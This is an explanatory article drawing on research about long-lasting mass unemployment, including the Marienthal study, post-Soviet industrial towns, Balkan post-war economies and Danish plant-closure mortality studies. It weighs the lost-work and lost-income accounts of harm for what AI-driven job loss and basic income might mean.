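# What regions with long-lasting mass unemployment suggest about AI-driven job loss

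## The places and how their joblessness is measured

Long-lasting mass unemployment is a shortage of jobs that persists in a town, region or country for decades. Parts of Europe and the United States have had it since their mines closed, their state factories failed or war wrecked their economies. Their experience is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because AI may take over enough work to leave large numbers of people without jobs. Researchers have studied what happened to health, life satisfaction, trust and voting in these places. How much of it would recur under AI depends on what caused the damage, which researchers disagree about.

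### Three groups of places

Industrial towns in Russia and Hungary lost jobs on a huge scale after communist rule collapsed between 1989 and 1991. *Deindustrialization and the Postsocialist Mortality Crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2021) reports that Hungarian manufacturing employment fell by 53% between 1987 and 1995, and total employment by 24%. Philadelphia, Cleveland and Chicago, by comparison, lost around 30% of their manufacturing workforce over fifteen years. Industrial employment fell more slowly in Russia, by 46% between 1987 and 1999, while total employment fell by 16%. But job counts understate the Russian shock, because firms often kept workers on the books and paid them less, or late. Between 1990 and 1993, Russian industrial output fell by 35% while industrial employment fell by only 9%. Many of the affected places were towns with one dominant employer, which often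 ran the housing, the clinic and the nursery as well.

Bosnia and Kosovo came out of the Yugoslav wars of the 1990s with very low employment. Bosnia's war, from 1992 to 1995, killed or wounded more than a tenth of the population and displaced over half of it, according to the World Bank's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2004). The World Bank series in FRED's *Employment to Population Ratio for Bosnia and Herzegovina* shows the share of people in work falling from 45.2% in 1991 to 37.3% in 2003. The series falls by less than a point a year even during the war, so the early figures are probably estimates rather than counts and deserve little weight. The research centre Analitika gives an employment rate of 31.7% for 2014. In Kosovo, where open war broke out in 1998–99, the best local figures come from the town of Peja. The think tank European Stability Initiative (ESI) found that the town's socially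 owned enterprises, the Yugoslav form of public firm, employed 10,200 people in 1990 and 1,500 ten years later, although by then some 10,000 people worked in small private businesses. ESI's *De-industrialisation And Its Consequences* (2002) also reports that unemployment across Kosovo was already 55.8% in 1987, so the war cannot be the whole explanation.

Coal regions in Germany, Britain and the United States declined over a much longer period, from the 1950s on. In the Ruhr, Germany's main coalfield, mining jobs fell from more than 600,000 in 1957 to fewer than 6,000 in 2016, according to the OECD's *Learning from past and ongoing transitions* (2023). In Appalachia, the mountainous mining region of the eastern United States, less than 6% of the former coal employment remains. The Ruhr lost about 99% of its coal jobs over nearly sixty years, while Hungary lost half its factory jobs in eight.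 The coal regions were also in rich countries where most other people still had work.

### Counting people without jobs

Statistical offices classify everyone of working age, usually 15 to 64, as employed, unemployed or inactive. The definitions in the Kosovo Agency of Statistics' *Labour Force Survey for 2024* (2025) follow the European standard. An employed person did any work for pay, profit or family gain during the survey week, or was temporarily absent from a job. An unemployed person had no work, could start within two weeks, and had taken specific steps to find a job in the past four weeks. Everyone else is inactive. The employed and the unemployed together make up the labour force.

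The rates follow from those boxes, and the important thing about them is that they do not share a denominator.

| Measure | Calculation | Kosovo 2024 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | unemployed ÷ labour force | 10.8% | 7.7% | 18.0% |
| Employment rate | employed ÷ all of working age | 38.6% | 55.9% | 21.2% |
| Inactivity rate | inactive ÷ all of working age | 56.8% | 39.4% | 74.1% |

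Kosovo's 10.8% unemployment rate for 2024 leaves out most of the people without work. Of 1,074,704 people of working age, 414,493 (about 39%) had jobs, 50,074 counted as unemployed and 610,137 (about 57%) were inactive. The rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which includes the employed and the unemployed but not the inactive.

A falling unemployment rate can hide a lasting shortage of jobs. In a group of 1,000 working-age people with Kosovo's proportions, 386 are in work and 47 are unemployed. If 20 of the unemployed stopped looking because they believed there was no work to find, the agency would class them as "discouraged workers", who count as inactive. That would leave 27 unemployed in a labour force of 413, and the unemployment rate would drop from 10.8% to about 6.5% without anyone having found a job. If the same 20 people emigrated instead, the unemployment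 rate would fall by the same amount, and the employment rate would rise a little because the working-age population would be smaller.

The unemployment rate can also understate improvement. Between 2023 and 2024, Kosovo's employment rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, but its unemployment rate fell by only 0.1 points because more people had entered the labour force.

The employment rate is also an imperfect measure, because it doesn't separate people who want a job from people who don't. Kosovo's inactive population includes students and people who keep house, some of whom would turn down a job, and a shortage of vacancies alone can't explain the wide employment gap between men and women. The unemployment rate therefore understates how many people lack work they would take, while the share without a job overstates it. The true figure includes hidden unemployment, meaning people who would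 work if jobs existed but whom the statistics record as sick, retired or inactive. In the old coalfields, the hidden unemployed came to be mainly people on sickness benefits.

Kosovo's low employment figure should in principle already include informal work, which is paid work that nobody registers, taxes or insures. The survey asks people what they did, not whether they had a contract, and it counts even unpaid work in a family business as employment. Some respondents presumably don't report cash jobs, but the survey found only 39 in 100 people working, and a great many would have to be hiding jobs for the true figure to be normal. Joblessness is also persistent, as 77.4% of the unemployed had been without work for more than a year.

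### Four ways to ask how people are doing

Harm is similarly hard to measure, because "wellbeing" covers several things that do not always rise and fall together. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind review of research on people who do not work, separates the main ones.

- Life satisfaction is a person's own rating of their life as a whole. Surveys ask how far people agree with statements such as "I am satisfied with my life".
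- Daily mood is what people feel as the day goes by: enjoyment and calm on one side, sadness, anger and stress on the other. Some studies have people reconstruct the previous day episode by episode and rate each one.
- Sense of purpose is the feeling that one's life has direction and meaning. Psychologists group it with personal growth and autonomy.
- Mental distress covers symptoms of anxiety, depression and the like. Researchers measure it with screening questionnaires such as the 12-item General Health Questionnaire, or from clinical diagnoses.

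Life satisfaction falls sharply when people lose their jobs, but in some studies the average daily mood of employed and unemployed people is about the same. Chan and colleagues attribute this to a "time-composition effect". Many people do not much enjoy working, and someone without a job spends those hours on other things. Suppose a worker rates eight hours on the job at 5 out of 10 and eight hours of free time at 7, for an average of 6. A jobless person who rates all sixteen waking hours at 6 has the same average, despite enjoying free time less than the worker does. When people rate their life satisfaction, they compare the life they have with the life they think they should have, and extra free time does little to narrow that gap.

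A sense of purpose can also change separately from life satisfaction. Most retirees stay satisfied with their lives, but in pooled studies retirement is associated with a small drop in purpose. Purpose can rise, however, for people who leave exhausting jobs with little autonomy. Measuring only mood may therefore make joblessness look harmless, while measuring only life satisfaction will miss whatever people gain from the free time.

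### Did the job loss cause the harm?

Unemployed people are on average less healthy and less satisfied than people with jobs. This alone is weak evidence that unemployment harms them, because ill or unhappy people lose jobs more often and find new ones more slowly. Comparisons between towns have the same problem. When work disappears, the young and healthy tend to leave, so the average health of those who remain gets worse even if no individual's does. Researchers can't ethically sack people at random to measure the effect, so they rely on three substitutes for such an experiment.

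Plant-closure studies cover displaced workers, people who lose a job because their employer closes or cuts staff. When a whole factory shuts, healthy and sick workers alike lose their jobs, so poor health cannot explain who lost them. Chan and colleagues describe a Danish study of this kind, which found that job loss raised mortality by 79% in the year it happened and that the risk of death was still 11% higher twenty years later. This is strong evidence, and it comes from a country with a generous welfare state. But workers from a closed Danish plant look for new jobs in an economy where most people have one, so the result does not directly show what happens when a whole town is looking for work.

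Studies that follow the same people over time compare each person with their earlier self. This removes the effect of fixed traits, such as a gloomy temperament, but not of a depression that begins shortly before the job loss and contributes to it. These studies can also test for scarring, which is harm that lasts after someone returns to work. A recent American study using updated methods cast doubt on scarring, but a later German study using the same methods found harm lasting at least five years after re-employment.

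*The effect of rapid privatisation on mortality in mono-industrial towns* (Azarova, Irdam and colleagues, 2017) compares twenty one-company towns in western Russia. In ten of them, the main enterprise transferred at least 90% of its shares to private owners within two years; in the other ten, it transferred less than half in any two-year period. The researchers matched fast-privatising towns with slower ones that were initially similar on eight measures, including population, income, pollution and death rate. Interviewers asked residents about the lives and deaths of their parents, siblings and partners, collecting information on 38,339 people. Working-age men had 13% higher mortality in the fast-privatising towns than in the slower ones, with a plausible range from 1% to 26%.

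That range is wide, and matching can only account for measured differences. In both sets of towns, about 13% of men were unemployed in the 1990s, so the study tests whether the speed of privatisation affected death rates and provides much weaker evidence about the effects of joblessness itself. Scheiring and colleagues come closer to testing those effects by following 52 Hungarian and 514 Russian towns as their industrial jobs disappeared, but they state that the correlations they found do not establish cause.

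### Three AI scenarios and four views

"AI-driven job loss" can mean partial, broad or near-total displacement, and evidence that fits one may be useless for another. In partial displacement, some occupations lose jobs while most adults go on working. The coal regions are the natural comparison, since miners lost their trade in economies that still had other work. In broad displacement, employment falls across the economy and stays low for years, which is closer to Hungary in the early 1990s or to Bosnia. In near-total displacement, most adults cannot find paid work. Even Kosovo does not match this. Most working-age people there have no job, but many of them are studying or running a household, and everyone knows people who work. None of the three scenarios specifies who would receive the wealth that AI produces, though joblessness would be different for people with a good income.

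There are four competing views of the evidence. The lost-work view, which goes back to the social psychologist Marie Jahoda, is that people suffer chiefly because they lose the latent benefits of work: a structured day, contact with others, shared purpose, status and regular activity. The main alternative is the lost-income view of the psychologist David Fryer, who argued that lack of money does most of the harm because it takes away people's ability to plan and control their lives. Others blame rapid change and collapsing institutions, arguing that the damage was worst where jobs, wages and public services all failed within a few years. Sceptics think these regions are a poor guide to the effects of AI because poverty, war and the end of communism shaped what happened there, and a rich, automated economy might have none of these.

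## Two accounts of the harm: lost work and lost income

Jahoda argued that the loss of work itself causes most of the harm of unemployment, while Fryer blamed the loss of money. Payments funded by the wealth from AI would remove most of the harm if Fryer was right, but would leave much of it in place if Jahoda was. The argument goes back to one Austrian village, where both sides can find supporting evidence.

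### The village that lost its mill

Marienthal was a textile village of 1,486 people near Vienna. It grew up around a single mill, and the mill company owned the houses. The spinning works closed in July 1929 and the looms stopped in February 1930. Two years later only one family in five had a member in regular work, and about three-quarters of families lived on unemployment payments. Otto Bauer, the leader of Austria's Social Democrats, suggested studying the village to settle a dispute over whether long unemployment makes people apathetic or revolutionary, as Marcus recounts in *Austria*.

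*Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, first published in 1933, describes how the researchers got close to the villagers. Everyone on the team had to do something useful in the village. They handed out clothes collected in Vienna, taught dressmaking and gymnastics, and held free medical consultations. One of them, Lotte Danziger, lived there from early December 1931 to mid-January 1932. The team opened a file on each of the 478 households and took down 62 life histories. Eighty people filled in an hour-by-hour record of a single day, and forty families wrote down what they ate for a week. The researchers also collected records kept for other purposes, such as library loans and newspaper subscriptions.

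The villagers had far more free time but did less with it. Library loans fell by 49% between 1929 and 1931, although the library had stopped charging and taken over another village's books. Eighty-eight of 100 men wore no watch. On the time sheets, men recorded five-minute tasks as taking a whole hour, and one 33-year-old described part of his morning as "in the meantime midday comes around".

Near the end of their stay, the researchers noticed that men crossed the village more slowly than women. They took a watch, hid behind a window, and counted how often people stopped along about 300 metres of the main street. Of 68 men, 46 stopped at least twice, compared with 5 of 32 women.

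This difference is some of the best evidence for the lost-work account. Husbands and wives lived on the same relief money, so poverty alone can't explain why the men lost their sense of time and the women didn't. The women still had households to run, and Jahoda and colleagues call them "merely unpaid, not really unemployed". Even so, many of the women missed the mill. They remembered doing housework late into the night after a shift, but said they would go back at once, and several added that money was not the only reason.

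The team sorted 100 families into four types by how they were coping. The table gives income per "consumer unit", which counts a child as less than an adult.

| Type of family | Typical signs | Number among the 100 | Average monthly income, schillings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbroken | orderly home, plans, still looking for work | 16 | 34 |
| Resigned | orderly home, few wants, no plans | 48 | 30 |
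| In despair | orderly home, depression, no more job-hunting | 11 | 25 |
| Apathetic | neglected home and children, no effort | 25 | 19 |

These were the families that most needed help, so they do not represent the village. The researchers estimated that 23% of all families in Marienthal were unbroken, 70% resigned, and 7% either in despair or apathetic. Resigned families kept the house clean, looked after their children and expected nothing. Only about 5% of families were apathetic by the researchers' definition, though people often cite the study as proof that unemployment produces apathy. Jahoda and colleagues predicted that resigned families would decline further as their clothes wore out and their relief expired, but they observed the village for only one winter and spring.

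The shares are rough. *An unemployed village* (Lazarsfeld, 1932), a preliminary report, put 39% of the population in the "broken" group, much closer to the share among the neediest hundred than to the later estimate for the village. In a foreword forty years later, Lazarsfeld conceded that the sampling was probably never very good and that the team had developed the types by intuition. Sixty people had also emigrated since 1930, 47 of them under forty, so the village had probably lost some of its most energetic residents before anyone classified them. The library records and the street counts deserve more weight because they don't depend on the researchers' judgement of character.

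### Jahoda's five benefits of work

About fifty years later, Jahoda developed a general theory from these observations. The obvious purpose of a job is to earn money, but it also has effects that nobody designed, and Jahoda argued that people need these to stay mentally healthy. *Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) describes these effects as five latent benefits, and Marienthal provides an example of what happens when each one is missing.

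- **A structured day.** Men who used to be "as regular as clockwork" now came home late for lunch.
- **Contact with people outside the family.** The mill had been the centre of social life, and one former worker said that a woman alone between her own four walls "isn't really alive".
- **Shared purpose**, meaning the sense of being useful to others in a common project. The villagers had once been proud of their park. Now almost everyone had time to look after it, and it ran wild.
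- **Status.** Under "occupation" on the time sheets, 52% of the men wrote "unemployed".
- **Regular activity.** Of 100 men, 35 spent the morning in idleness and 41 the afternoon.

Jahoda claimed that no institution other than employment supplies all of these things regularly and in sufficient amounts, though jobs are not their only source. Hobbies and voluntary work usually fall short, partly because people tend to be idle when nobody sets them goals. So even a poor job should be better for mental health than no job. In *The need for work*, a survey of 998 people in Germany, even unskilled manual workers reported more of these benefits than people without jobs, which offers some support for this view.

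When Jahoda returned to Marienthal in late 1933, Austria's new authoritarian government was pushing the unemployed into a work service. She opposed the regime but defended the scheme, because she thought only some kind of work could counter the resignation among the unemployed. Austria recently tested a version of that idea, a job guarantee, in the same village.

### Deaths after a workplace closes

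The strongest modern evidence that losing a job can do grave harm comes from a Danish study of plant closures, *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation* (Browning and Heinesen, 2011). It used national registers to follow 33,070 men whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. All were full-time workers with steady employment records. The study compared them with a much larger group of men whose workplaces were not shrinking, giving most weight to those who resembled the displaced men in age, pay, industry, past illness and dozens of other respects.

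The 2011 working paper reports that mortality was 84% higher in the year of the closure, 36% higher over the first four years, 17% higher over ten and 10% higher over twenty. These numbers differ slightly from the 79% and 11% that Chan and colleagues report. Each of the longer figures covers a whole period, so the 11% is very probably an average over two decades, not the extra risk in the twentieth year. About 14 in every 1,000 displaced men died within four years, of whom about 10 would have died anyway.

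Deaths from circulatory disease, suicide, alcohol and traffic accidents contributed to the higher mortality. Cancer deaths did not rise, which makes the result more credible, because cancer usually develops slowly and an early rise would have suggested that the displaced men were already less healthy. The effect on mortality was larger where local unemployment was high, so the harm may be worse in regions where most employers have gone.

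Browning and Heinesen list lost earnings as a possible cause of the men's deaths, alongside the loss of colleagues, self-esteem and daily structure. Their data cannot separate these causes, so the study doesn't clearly support Jahoda's account. Lost income could have mattered even with Denmark's generous unemployment support, because benefits don't replace a whole wage and displaced workers often earn less for years, even in a new job.

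Comparing countries helps a little. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) studied long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. Their annual death rates were 50–100% above the expected level in the year after job loss and still 10–15% above it twenty years later. The immediate effect was about as large in Denmark. The later effect was probably smaller there, since the average increase over the whole twenty years was only 10%, including the first years, when the effect was largest. Browning and Heinesen also cite a Swedish study that found more deaths in the first four years after a closure and no effect after that.

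Generous support may do little about the initial shock but limit the damage that builds up afterwards. This is only tentative, because the studies covered different men and decades and used different methods. But the early deaths are hard to blame on poverty alone, because they came before most families in a rich country would have used up their savings and benefits.

### Fryer's case for money

In Jahoda's account, unemployed people drift because the institution that organised their days has gone. Fryer thought of them as planners who would organise their own lives if they had the means. A wage lets someone commit to things months or years ahead, such as a lease, a training course or a child's apprenticeship, which someone on a small and uncertain income can't safely do. Plans keep failing for lack of money, and after a while the person stops making them. An observer who meets that person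 two years later sees apathy and may blame the lack of work.

The philosopher Jennifer Morton makes a similar argument about poverty in general. In *Trapped in the Present*, she defines poverty as a situation that systematically undermines a reasonable person's ability to act for the future. On this view, giving up on long-term plans is a sensible response to circumstances, not a sign of a damaged personality.

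Much of what happened in Marienthal fits Fryer's account. Families lived on about a quarter of their former wages, and they could not count on even that. Regular relief lasted 20 to 30 weeks, followed by emergency assistance at about 80% of that rate, which stopped after another 22 to 52 weeks. Of 38 schoolchildren, 19 brought dry bread or nothing for lunch on the day before the fortnightly payment, compared with 2 on the day after. One man sent 130 job applications in his first year without work and received no reply. By the time the researchers met him, he had given up applying and was worried about the cost of stamps.

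Jahoda and colleagues noted that incomes also fell steadily from the unbroken families to the apathetic ones. A difference of about five schillings a month decided whether a family could buy sugar or had to use saccharine, and they thought it also largely determined which group the family belonged to. But the table can't show that low income caused the apathy. Relief depended on a person's work record, and in one of the most neglected households the husband received nothing because he had never worked regularly. That family may well have been in trouble before the mill closed.

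The decline in free activities, such as borrowing library books, looks like a problem for Fryer's account. The Social Democrats' serious newspaper, discounted to four groschen for the unemployed, lost 60% of its subscribers between 1927 and 1930, while a lighter paper costing ten groschen lost only 27%. If people had cancelled only to save money, the cheaper paper should have kept more of its subscribers. Fryer's supporters can reply that money worries also use up attention. One woman who had known most of the books in the library told the researchers that she read less because "we have other problems these days".

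Better evidence for Fryer's account comes from comparing places that pay the unemployed different amounts. Cylus, Glymour and Avendano (2014) compared American states between 1968 and 2008. When unemployment rose, suicide rose less in states with more generous unemployment payments, although the difference was small. These payments don't give anyone colleagues or a reason to get up, so if only the latent benefits of work mattered, larger payments should have made no difference.

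Riumallo-Herl and colleagues (2014) compared older workers in the United States and Europe around the recession of 2008. Depressive symptoms increased after firm closures in both places, but significantly more in the United States. This fits Fryer's account too, but it is a less clean test because American workers often lose their health insurance along with the job, and the two labour markets differ in many other ways.

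### Testing the two accounts together

Creed and Macintyre (2001) tested the two theories against each other by surveying unemployed Australians about their finances, their access to the five latent benefits and their wellbeing. Chan and colleagues report that financial strain was the strongest single predictor of poor wellbeing. Status, time structure and shared purpose also predicted wellbeing, while social contact and regular activity did not. The result supports Fryer's emphasis on money, but also Jahoda's claim that lost income alone does not explain the harm. However, the survey was taken at one point in time, and depressed people may judge their finances more harshly than others would.

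Paul and colleagues later combined the results of many such studies and found that employed people reported more of all five latent benefits than unemployed people did, and less financial strain. All six factors independently predicted mental health, including the two that had made no difference in the Australian survey. Together they explained 19% of the variation in mental health between people. That figure doesn't measure how much of the harm would remain if money were no longer a problem.

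Retired people are harder for Jahoda's theory to explain. Paul and colleagues found that they lacked the latent benefits almost as much as unemployed people did, though they were not short of money. If the latent benefits were as necessary as Jahoda believed, retirement should make most people miserable. But Chan and colleagues report that over 90% of American retirees are satisfied with their lives, and that about 70% of people go through retirement with little change in wellbeing.

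Retirees differ from the unemployed in two other ways. Most of them chose to stop working, and nobody thinks less of them for it. The 20–30% who feel that they had to retire do much worse, even after adjusting for health and income. Chan and colleagues also cite evidence that unemployed people can become happier on reaching retirement age, although neither their income nor their routine changes. The most likely explanation is status, because a 66-year-old without a job is seen as a pensioner rather than as someone who has failed to find work. Jahoda's account therefore holds up best in a narrower form, in which losing one's standing among people who work hurts more than having empty days. That leaves open how much unemployment would hurt if most of the neighbours were out of work too.

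### Would payments be enough?

For AI, the dispute matters most to proposals for a universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Jahoda's account implies that it would prevent hunger and debt but leave many recipients without structure, purpose or status. Fryer's account implies that it would remove most of the harm if it were large enough and people could rely on it. If a government or an AI company could cut the payment at will, recipients would have money to spend but could not safely plan a decade ahead. Marienthal's relief was too small and too unreliable to show how an adequate, reliable income would have worked.

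Chan and colleagues are closer to Jahoda. They conclude that purely material measures such as basic income are "valuable but highly insufficient". In their review, how people fare without work depends on three things: whether they chose to stop and keep control over their lives afterwards, whether they have other sources of what jobs provide, and how society treats people who don't work, both in its attitudes and in its safety nets. They therefore recommend acting on all three alongside income. Their point about control overlaps with Fryer's. They warn that people who depend financially on a spouse can find it harder to leave a bad relationship and are exposed if the support ends. They see a similar risk for people who would depend on the state or on whoever controls AI.

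The evidence supports "insufficient" better than "highly". Studies of unemployment find harm beyond what the fall in income explains, and the early deaths in Denmark suggest the same. But most of these people had also lost part of their income and much of their security, and adjusting for current income doesn't remove the effect of worrying about future income.

Lottery winners, another group in the review, did receive large sums. In studies from Sweden and the United States, between 85% and 89% of them kept working. This shows that most people with jobs want to keep them, at least while everyone around them works, but not that they would suffer badly without them. Many Swedish winners used the money to work less, by taking unpaid leave or cutting their hours. The average Swedish prize, just under $400,000 in today's money, also wouldn't support most people for life.

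Retirees are the largest group who live on regular payments without working, and most of them do well, which counts against the judgement "highly insufficient". In defence of Chan and colleagues, most workers displaced by AI would not have a choice, so people forced into retirement may be a better guide than those who looked forward to it. But the review also reports that older volunteers benefit from as little as one or two hours a week. If that held for younger people, the gap that payments leave might be easy to fill. Healthier and more sociable people are more likely to volunteer, though, so volunteering probably doesn't cause all of that benefit.

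The review includes no group of working-age adults who lost their jobs involuntarily and then received a generous income for life. Without such a group, nobody can say whether payments would remove a fifth of the harm or four-fifths. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that none of their populations directly matches an AI future. Experiments that offer some people cash and others work come closer to measuring how much of the harm payments would remove.

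### Meaning that does not transfer

Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, suggests on philosophical grounds that even a good income and plenty to do might not make up for losing work. The paper responds to writers who are relaxed about the end of work because they think people can find meaning elsewhere. John Danaher, whom Scripter discusses, argues that nothing about paid work makes it the only route to excellence, community or status. He thinks that work is on balance bad for people and that automation could free them for better things.

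Scripter accepts that there are many other sources of meaning but argues that they are not interchangeable, because what matters to a person depends on a history of training, effort, friendships and reputation within a particular world. Someone who has spent thirty years becoming a respected weaver can't transfer that meaning to a choir or a football club, even if these are just as worthwhile. Scripter coins the terms "meaning whacks" and "meaning wipes" for what might happen if AI overturns existing sources of meaning quickly and on a large scale. The argument concerns a transitional period in which many people have lost their jobs and many others still have theirs.

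The difference from Jahoda's view matters for policy. Almost any job provides Jahoda's five benefits, so a displaced weaver could recover them in a warehouse or on a public works scheme. If Scripter is right, part of the loss would remain even then. A small example comes from Marienthal, where the company kept sixty men on to dismantle the mill. One of them, a member of the workers' council, turned the job down. It offered wages, companionship and regular activity in a village with almost no other work, but he did not want to help destroy the place where he had worked.

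Scripter's argument shows that such losses are possible, but not how common or lasting they would be. The small average drop in purpose at retirement suggests that they are modest for many people. But retirement comes at an age when people expect it, while a 45-year-old whose profession disappears has had no such preparation. The argument also applies mainly to people who have built a life around their work. Children who grow up after the jobs have gone would have no career to lose, though they would still need something else to build a life around.

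## The view that speed and collapsing institutions did the harm: post-Soviet industrial towns

Jahoda and Fryer started with an unemployed person and asked what that person lacked, while researchers who study the collapse of communism tend to start with the town. They think job loss becomes deadly when it happens within a few years and people also lose wages, public services and everyone's sense of security. Their main evidence is the wave of early deaths in Eastern Europe in the 1990s.

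### The deaths of the 1990s

According to *Deindustrialisation and the post-socialist mortality crisis* (Scheiring, Azarova and colleagues, 2023), the crisis caused around seven million more deaths than would normally have occurred. The total depends on how many deaths one assumes there would have been without the crisis. In *The Socio-Economics of Health and Dying*, Scheiring cites a UNICEF estimate of 3.26 million for 1990–99. Even the lower figure would make this one of the largest losses of life since the Second World War outside war and famine.

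Most of the dead were men of working age. Scheiring and King (2022) report in *Deindustrialization, social disintegration, and health* that male life expectancy in Russia fell from 64.6 years in 1988 to 57.6 in 1994. In 1988, Russian men could expect to live 2.8 years less than the average for men in Czechia, Poland and Slovakia. That gap grew to 10.9 years in the early 1990s, while the gap between Hungary and the same three countries grew from 1.8 years to 3.6. The gaps widened partly because men in those three countries were living longer.

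The pattern of deaths counts against a simple version of the lost-income view, in which people die because they can't afford food or medicine. Infant mortality fell during the crisis, although it usually rises when medical care breaks down or extreme poverty spreads. Russia's wealthier, more urban and more industrial regions had more excess deaths than its poorer ones. Scheiring and colleagues cite an estimate that heart and circulatory disease accounted for 42% of the rise in male mortality in Russia between 1989 and 1994, and hazardous drinking for another 32%. This evidence is compatible with Fryer's version of the lost-income view, which is about insecurity and the loss of control over one's life.

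### What a town lost with its firm

In the Russian research, a one-company town is a place where a single enterprise employed at least 7.5% of the whole population and the next largest was no more than a third of its size. Because the population includes children and pensioners, the enterprise employed a larger share of the town's workers. In a town of 20,000 people, it provided at least 1,500 jobs, and most shops and services depended on what those workers spent.

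The enterprise also did much of what a town council or welfare office does elsewhere. It owned flats and ran clinics, canteens, nurseries, sports clubs and holiday homes. Russian enterprises spent 3–5% of GDP on these services, and East European firms about half as much. New owners usually stopped providing them. Local authorities were supposed to take them over but had large budget deficits.

A dismissed worker could therefore lose a wage, a doctor and a nursery place at about the same time. Medical Xpress (2009) calls this a "double whammy". Workers who kept their jobs lost many of the same services, so the harm could spread well beyond the unemployed. Jahoda's and Fryer's theories explain little of this wider harm, because both concern people who are out of work.

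### Fast and slow privatisation

The argument about speed became prominent through *Mass privatisation and the post-communist mortality crisis* (Stuckler, King and McKee, 2009), which examined whether working-age men died at higher rates in countries that privatised state firms quickly. The study counted a country as a mass privatiser if it transferred at least a quarter of its large state enterprises to private owners within two years. It linked these programmes to a 12.8% rise in deaths and suggested that the effect came mainly through unemployment. KHPG's news report on the study, *Privatisation raised death rate*, adds that some countries with good social support networks withstood the turmoil better.

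Two economists soon challenged the finding. Earle and Gehlbach (2010), in *Did Mass Privatisation Really Increase Post-Communist Mortality?*, redid the calculation for the former Soviet Union, the only part of the region where the correlation had appeared, with three changes:

- They recoded the measure of mass privatisation to match its published definition, because the original data did not.
- They allowed a year or two between the policy and the deaths. As Earle told RFE/RL, nobody would expect people to start dying as soon as a privatisation programme began.
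- They allowed for each country's long-term trend in mortality.

Any one of these changes substantially weakened the correlation, and any two removed it. In a longer paper, *Mass Privatisation and the Post-Communist Mortality Crisis*, Earle and Gehlbach also found no evidence that privatisation raised mortality across Russia's regions, and little support for the idea that unemployment linked the two.

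The exchange became bitter. Stuckler and colleagues subtitled their reply, *The disappearing health effects of rapid privatisation* (2012), "a case of statistical obscurantism?" Gerry (2012), in *Re-revisiting the mass privatisation–mortality debate*, answered that nobody was denying the deaths, but that data from 24 countries over up to 14 years could not show that mass privatisation was a crucial cause. This seems right. Countries that privatised quickly differed from the others in many ways, and the result deserves little weight because it disappears after two reasonable changes to the analysis.

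Azarova and colleagues avoided much of this problem by comparing matched towns within one country. They found that working-age men had 13% higher mortality in the fast-privatising towns. The data came from 13,932 interviews and covered 12,086 men, 1,190 of whom died between 1992 and 1998.

The 13% may be too low, because it is adjusted for differences in drinking, smoking, marriage and poverty. If rapid privatisation drove men to drink, adjusting for drinking removes some of the effect that the study was meant to measure. Adjusted only for age, education and occupation, the difference was 17% (range 5% to 31%).

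Two other checks make the result more convincing. The two groups of towns had similar mortality between 1985 and 1991, before privatisation began, so the fast-privatising towns had not always been less healthy. Mortality among relatives who had spent much of the 1990s living elsewhere also did not differ between the groups, so families in the fast-privatising towns were not simply more prone to early death.

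Recorded joblessness can't explain why the fast-privatising towns were deadlier, since about 13% of men were without work in both groups of towns. Men without work did die at a rate about 40% higher than unskilled manual workers, although illness may have kept some of them out of work.

Unpaid wages, fear of dismissal and the loss of company services are all plausible causes, but Azarova and colleagues could not test which of these mattered because they had no town-level data on wages or services. Their measure of joblessness is also crude. If a factory had sent a man home for months without pay in 1994, his widow, interviewed in 2015, would probably not have described him as jobless at the time. The 13% may therefore understate how much work was lost in the fast-privatising towns.

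The study is too small to show whether women were harmed, though its results for them are often read as showing no effect. Women's estimated mortality was 18% higher in the fast-privatising towns, a slightly larger increase than men's, but only 406 women in the analysis died, and the plausible range ran from 3% lower to 43% higher.

This research is not independent of the 2009 study, because King and McKee worked on both. *Mortality in Transition* (Irdam, King and colleagues, 2016), the protocol for the project that produced this research, also lists testing the link between privatisation and mortality as one of the project's aims. The research does support one of the critics' points, because if joblessness was equally common in both groups of towns, Earle and Gehlbach were right to doubt that privatisation raised mortality through unemployment.

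### Factory jobs and deaths in Hungary and Russia

Scheiring's team measured job loss more directly, by tracking the fall in industrial employment in each town. The effect sizes reported here come from the 2021 working paper that preceded the 2023 article.

In Hungary, Scheiring and colleagues compared 16 towns that lost at least half their industrial jobs between 1989 and 1995 with 36 that lost fewer. Men in the 16 towns had 21% higher odds of dying in those years, after adjustments for age, education, drinking, smoking, and the town's size and unemployment. The two groups had shown no such difference between 1985 and 1988. A separate analysis of official death records found about 1.7 more male deaths per 100,000 inhabitants for each 1% fall in industrial employment.

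The relationship was weaker in the 514 Russian towns. Each 1% fall in industrial employment was associated with about 0.5 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people, counting men and women together. The median town lost 39% of its industrial jobs, which would correspond to about 20 extra deaths per 100,000. Russia's overall death rate rose by about 40% in the early 1990s, or several hundred deaths per 100,000. Differences in factory job losses between towns can therefore account for only a small part of that rise.

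Economic collapse may still have mattered in Russia. The method removes the effects of anything that struck all the towns in the same year, such as inflation, and Russian firms often stopped paying workers instead of dismissing them. A comparison of the two countries shows that job counts alone are a poor guide to how many people died.

| | Hungary | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in industrial employment | 53% (manufacturing, 1987–95) | 46% (1987–99) |
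| Gap in male life expectancy, 1988 | 1.8 years | 2.8 years |
| Same gap during the crisis | 3.6 years | 10.9 years |
| Unemployment benefit | 70% of previous pay for six months, with payments lasting up to 24 months | on average 12% of the average wage in 1993, for about five months |
| Privatisation of state firms | more gradual and orderly | rapid and chaotic |

Hungary lost a larger share of its factory jobs than Russia, and lost them faster, yet far fewer of its people died. Scheiring and colleagues think that social policy made much of the difference. Hungary's unemployment benefits were generous at first, and the government encouraged older workers to retire early. Early retirement hid a good deal of unemployment, but it also gave people a regular income and the respectable status of pensioner. In Russia, only 12% of the unemployed received any help in 1992.

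One result from the Hungarian towns weakly supports this explanation. After adjustments for job losses and personal characteristics, men in towns with more registered unemployment had slightly lower odds of dying, though the association was significant only in some versions of the analysis. Unemployment itself presumably didn't protect health, but registered people received benefits, so the unemployment figure may partly measure how many people without work had an income.

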